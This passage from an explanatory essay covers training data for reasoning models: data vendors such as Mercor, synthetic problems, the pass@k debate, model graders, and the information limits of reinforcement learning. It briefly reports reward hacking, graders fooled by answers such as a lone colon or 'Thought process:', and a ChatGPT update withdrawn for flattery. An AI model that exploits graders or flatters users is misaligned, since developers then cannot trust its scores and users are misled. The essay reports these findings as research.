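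*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic") (茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its experts, which would be about $410 million in the first half of the year. At the wage cost Villalobos and colleagues calculated for ordinary writing, this would buy at most 200 billion tokens, a little over 1% of Llama 3's training set. Developers are evidently paying for something other than volume. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) explains that Mercor's experts write tasks and scoring rules. Deeptune, which Mercor bought in July, builds the copies of business software in which models carry out the tasks. Mercor's revenue also includes evaluation and other services, so it is only a rough guide to spending on training tasks.

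### Problems from programs, models and users

Programs can write problems at almost no cost by starting from the answer. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, had a program generate a chain of arithmetic steps and turn it into a story, for example about the animals in a zoo. The answer and every correct intermediate step are therefore known, and the program can make the problem harder by adding steps.

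Models can write more varied problems. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 project, a model wrote small programming puzzles for itself and a Python interpreter supplied the correct answers. The model earned the highest scores for writing puzzles it solved only occasionally, which kept the difficulty in a useful range. Both methods work best where a computer can calculate the answer, and they help much less with the office work that developers now want models to learn. One researcher told Barber and Denain that people often have a model copy a website, but that the copies have too many errors to be useful.

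Products with many users supply realistic problems and, sometimes, feedback that can be used to grade the answers. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in September 2025 that it was training its suggestion model on whether users accepted each suggestion. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. But people can approve of bad answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that was too flattering, and later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem.

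Access to this data is as uneven as access to private messages. Companies such as Salesforce know their own software and its unusual cases better than any outsider, and some have formed partnerships with AI developers. Amazon, by contrast, has blocked most AI agents from its site.

### Whether training creates new abilities

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to use abilities it gained in pretraining, then pretraining data still limits what the model can do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models caught up and then did better when both had tens or hundreds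 of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts before the training than after it.

Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve over many attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises one success rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Its average on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, but the trained model would solve only one.

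Critics replied that a model given many attempts has many chances to guess the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, and found that the trained models did better at every number of attempts. But guessing probably does not explain all of the original model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its rarest correct answers to school mathematics problems, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

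Chen and colleagues object for a different reason. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 1. Further training on the problem cannot raise that score, but can make the model's solutions to other problems less varied. In their experiment, the last 15 training passes raised success on single attempts from 37.3% to 37.7%, but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but the average does not show this gain because more problems changed from solvable to unsolvable.

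The clearest evidence of new abilities comes from tasks that the original model almost never solves. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model failed every puzzle in one family of artificial puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. After several stages of reinforcement learning, it solved all of them.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) traced the source of such a gain in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a small model on a game of replacing strings of letters according to fixed rules, then gave it problems too long to solve one basic step at a time. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve the hard problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several basic steps into one, something it had never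 seen in pretraining. These shortcuts became its main method only after about 12,500 rounds of training, so a short experiment would have missed them.

Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but then stopped helping. It trains the model to copy everything in a successful attempt, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. Reinforcement learning discourages such steps if they are more common in failed attempts than in successful ones.

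Zhang and colleagues explain much of the disagreement. They pretrained models on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 steps, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of different lengths. On problems of the lengths used in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the success rate on single attempts but not the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128), as Yue and colleagues had found. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the models could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42 percentage points. The gain disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

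Later results are still mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. It also found that short training mostly improved the format of the answers, while 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41% even when format did not count. *LUMOS* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning builds real reasoning ability in 7-billion-parameter models, but mainly makes 32-billion-parameter models more efficient at finding answers they could already reach. Studies of the models' internal workings disagree too. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's output but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors, while *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample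 Difficulty* identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that appeared only during training.

For long tasks, it is hard to tell a new ability from a more reliable old one. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete a 20-step task about once in 1,250 attempts. At 97% per step, it will succeed more than half the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that training on simple subtasks can produce complex chains of reasoning that the original model did not have. But the model must first be able to do the subtasks, and most of that ability comes from pretraining.

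### Whether the gains reach other work

Programs cannot check most kinds of work. A legal brief or a building design can be good in many ways, and people may disagree about which brief or design is best. Developers therefore hope that practice on checkable tasks will improve models' reasoning in general, or that models can grade the work that programs can't check.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model could apply what it had learned to arithmetic stories on a new subject. When stories on that subject made up at least 1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning produced large gains on them, even on the hardest problems, but at 0.1% or less the model could not carry over what it had learned. The pretraining examples on the new subject were all simple two-step problems, so the model needed only some familiarity with the subject. The model was very small, but the result suggests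 that broad human text will remain necessary even if most of the computation goes to scored attempts.

Evidence from industry also suggests that transfer is limited. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but improve other skills less, and suppliers now expect more growth in tasks based on office work. Developers also pay for copies of Slack to use in training, which they would have little reason to do if practice in mathematics were enough. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from Mercor, found that 29 public AI benchmarks covered only 924 of the 18,797 tasks listed for American occupations. Mercor sells training tasks, so it has an interest in showing a shortage, and its count leaves out private tasks that developers use for training.

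A model can reach a correct final answer through poor reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on one set of geometry problems tended to produce steps that others could check and that affected the answer, but not in every case. Zhang and colleagues found that grading the intermediate steps as well as the final answer reduced reward hacking, but in most subjects no program can grade those steps.

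The usual substitute is a model that scores the work against a list of criteria written by experts. In OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of medical conversations published in 2025, a model's judgments agreed with doctors' about as well as doctors' agreed with one another. But a grader that is accurate on ordinary answers can fail once another model trains against it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that model graders often accepted an answer consisting only of a colon or a phrase such as "Thought process:". A model trained against such a grader would quickly learn to give these answers. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) warns that rules cannot handle complex tasks and that learned graders are vulnerable to reward hacking, though it proposes an alternative and so has a reason to stress these weaknesses.

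Model graders can therefore extend the method to more kinds of work, but experts still have to write the criteria and check for exploits.

### Why tokens are the wrong unit

A pass-or-fail mark contains at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that early reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, and so learned less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ordinary text contains far more information per token. Chinchilla's loss of about 2 nats per token equals nearly 3 bits, although most of that is detail no model could have predicted.

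A million tasks with 64 attempts each, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, would produce 640 billion tokens, but the pass-or-fail marks would contain at most 64 million bits, or 8 megabytes. Doubling the number of attempts would double the number of tokens without adding any new problems. Counting only the instructions would be just as misleading. At 1,000 tokens each, they would total 1 billion tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of Llama 3's training set, yet they might improve a model's programming far more than the same amount of web text.

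*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls the success of reinforcement learning puzzling for this reason. One likely explanation is that some bits are more useful than others. A mark shows whether a whole line of reasoning worked, while many of the bits in a web page concern the author's choice of words. A model that can already reason in several ways also needs relatively little information to learn which way works best. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to software for training models, recommends adjusting fewer parameters for reinforcement learning because each attempt yields only about one bit.

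Because the yield is low, this training still takes a lot of computation. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published results to compare two ways of improving a reasoning model. Letting the model use 100 times more computation per answer typically improved it as much as using 10,000 times more computation in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that this estimate is based on little data and that methods have probably become more efficient since. It also argues that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they could not do before with any amount of computation per answer.

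The formula C = 0.3 D² does not apply to this kind of training, because a developer can spend more computation on the same tasks by making more or longer attempts. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI suggests that computation could therefore keep growing while human data grows much more slowly. This is plausible only if the supply of useful tasks grows fast enough.

An estimate of the data stock should list checkable tasks separately instead of converting them to tokens. It should count the different tasks that have a reliable grader and are neither too easy nor too hard for the model being trained. This count changes as the model improves, and no developer publishes it.
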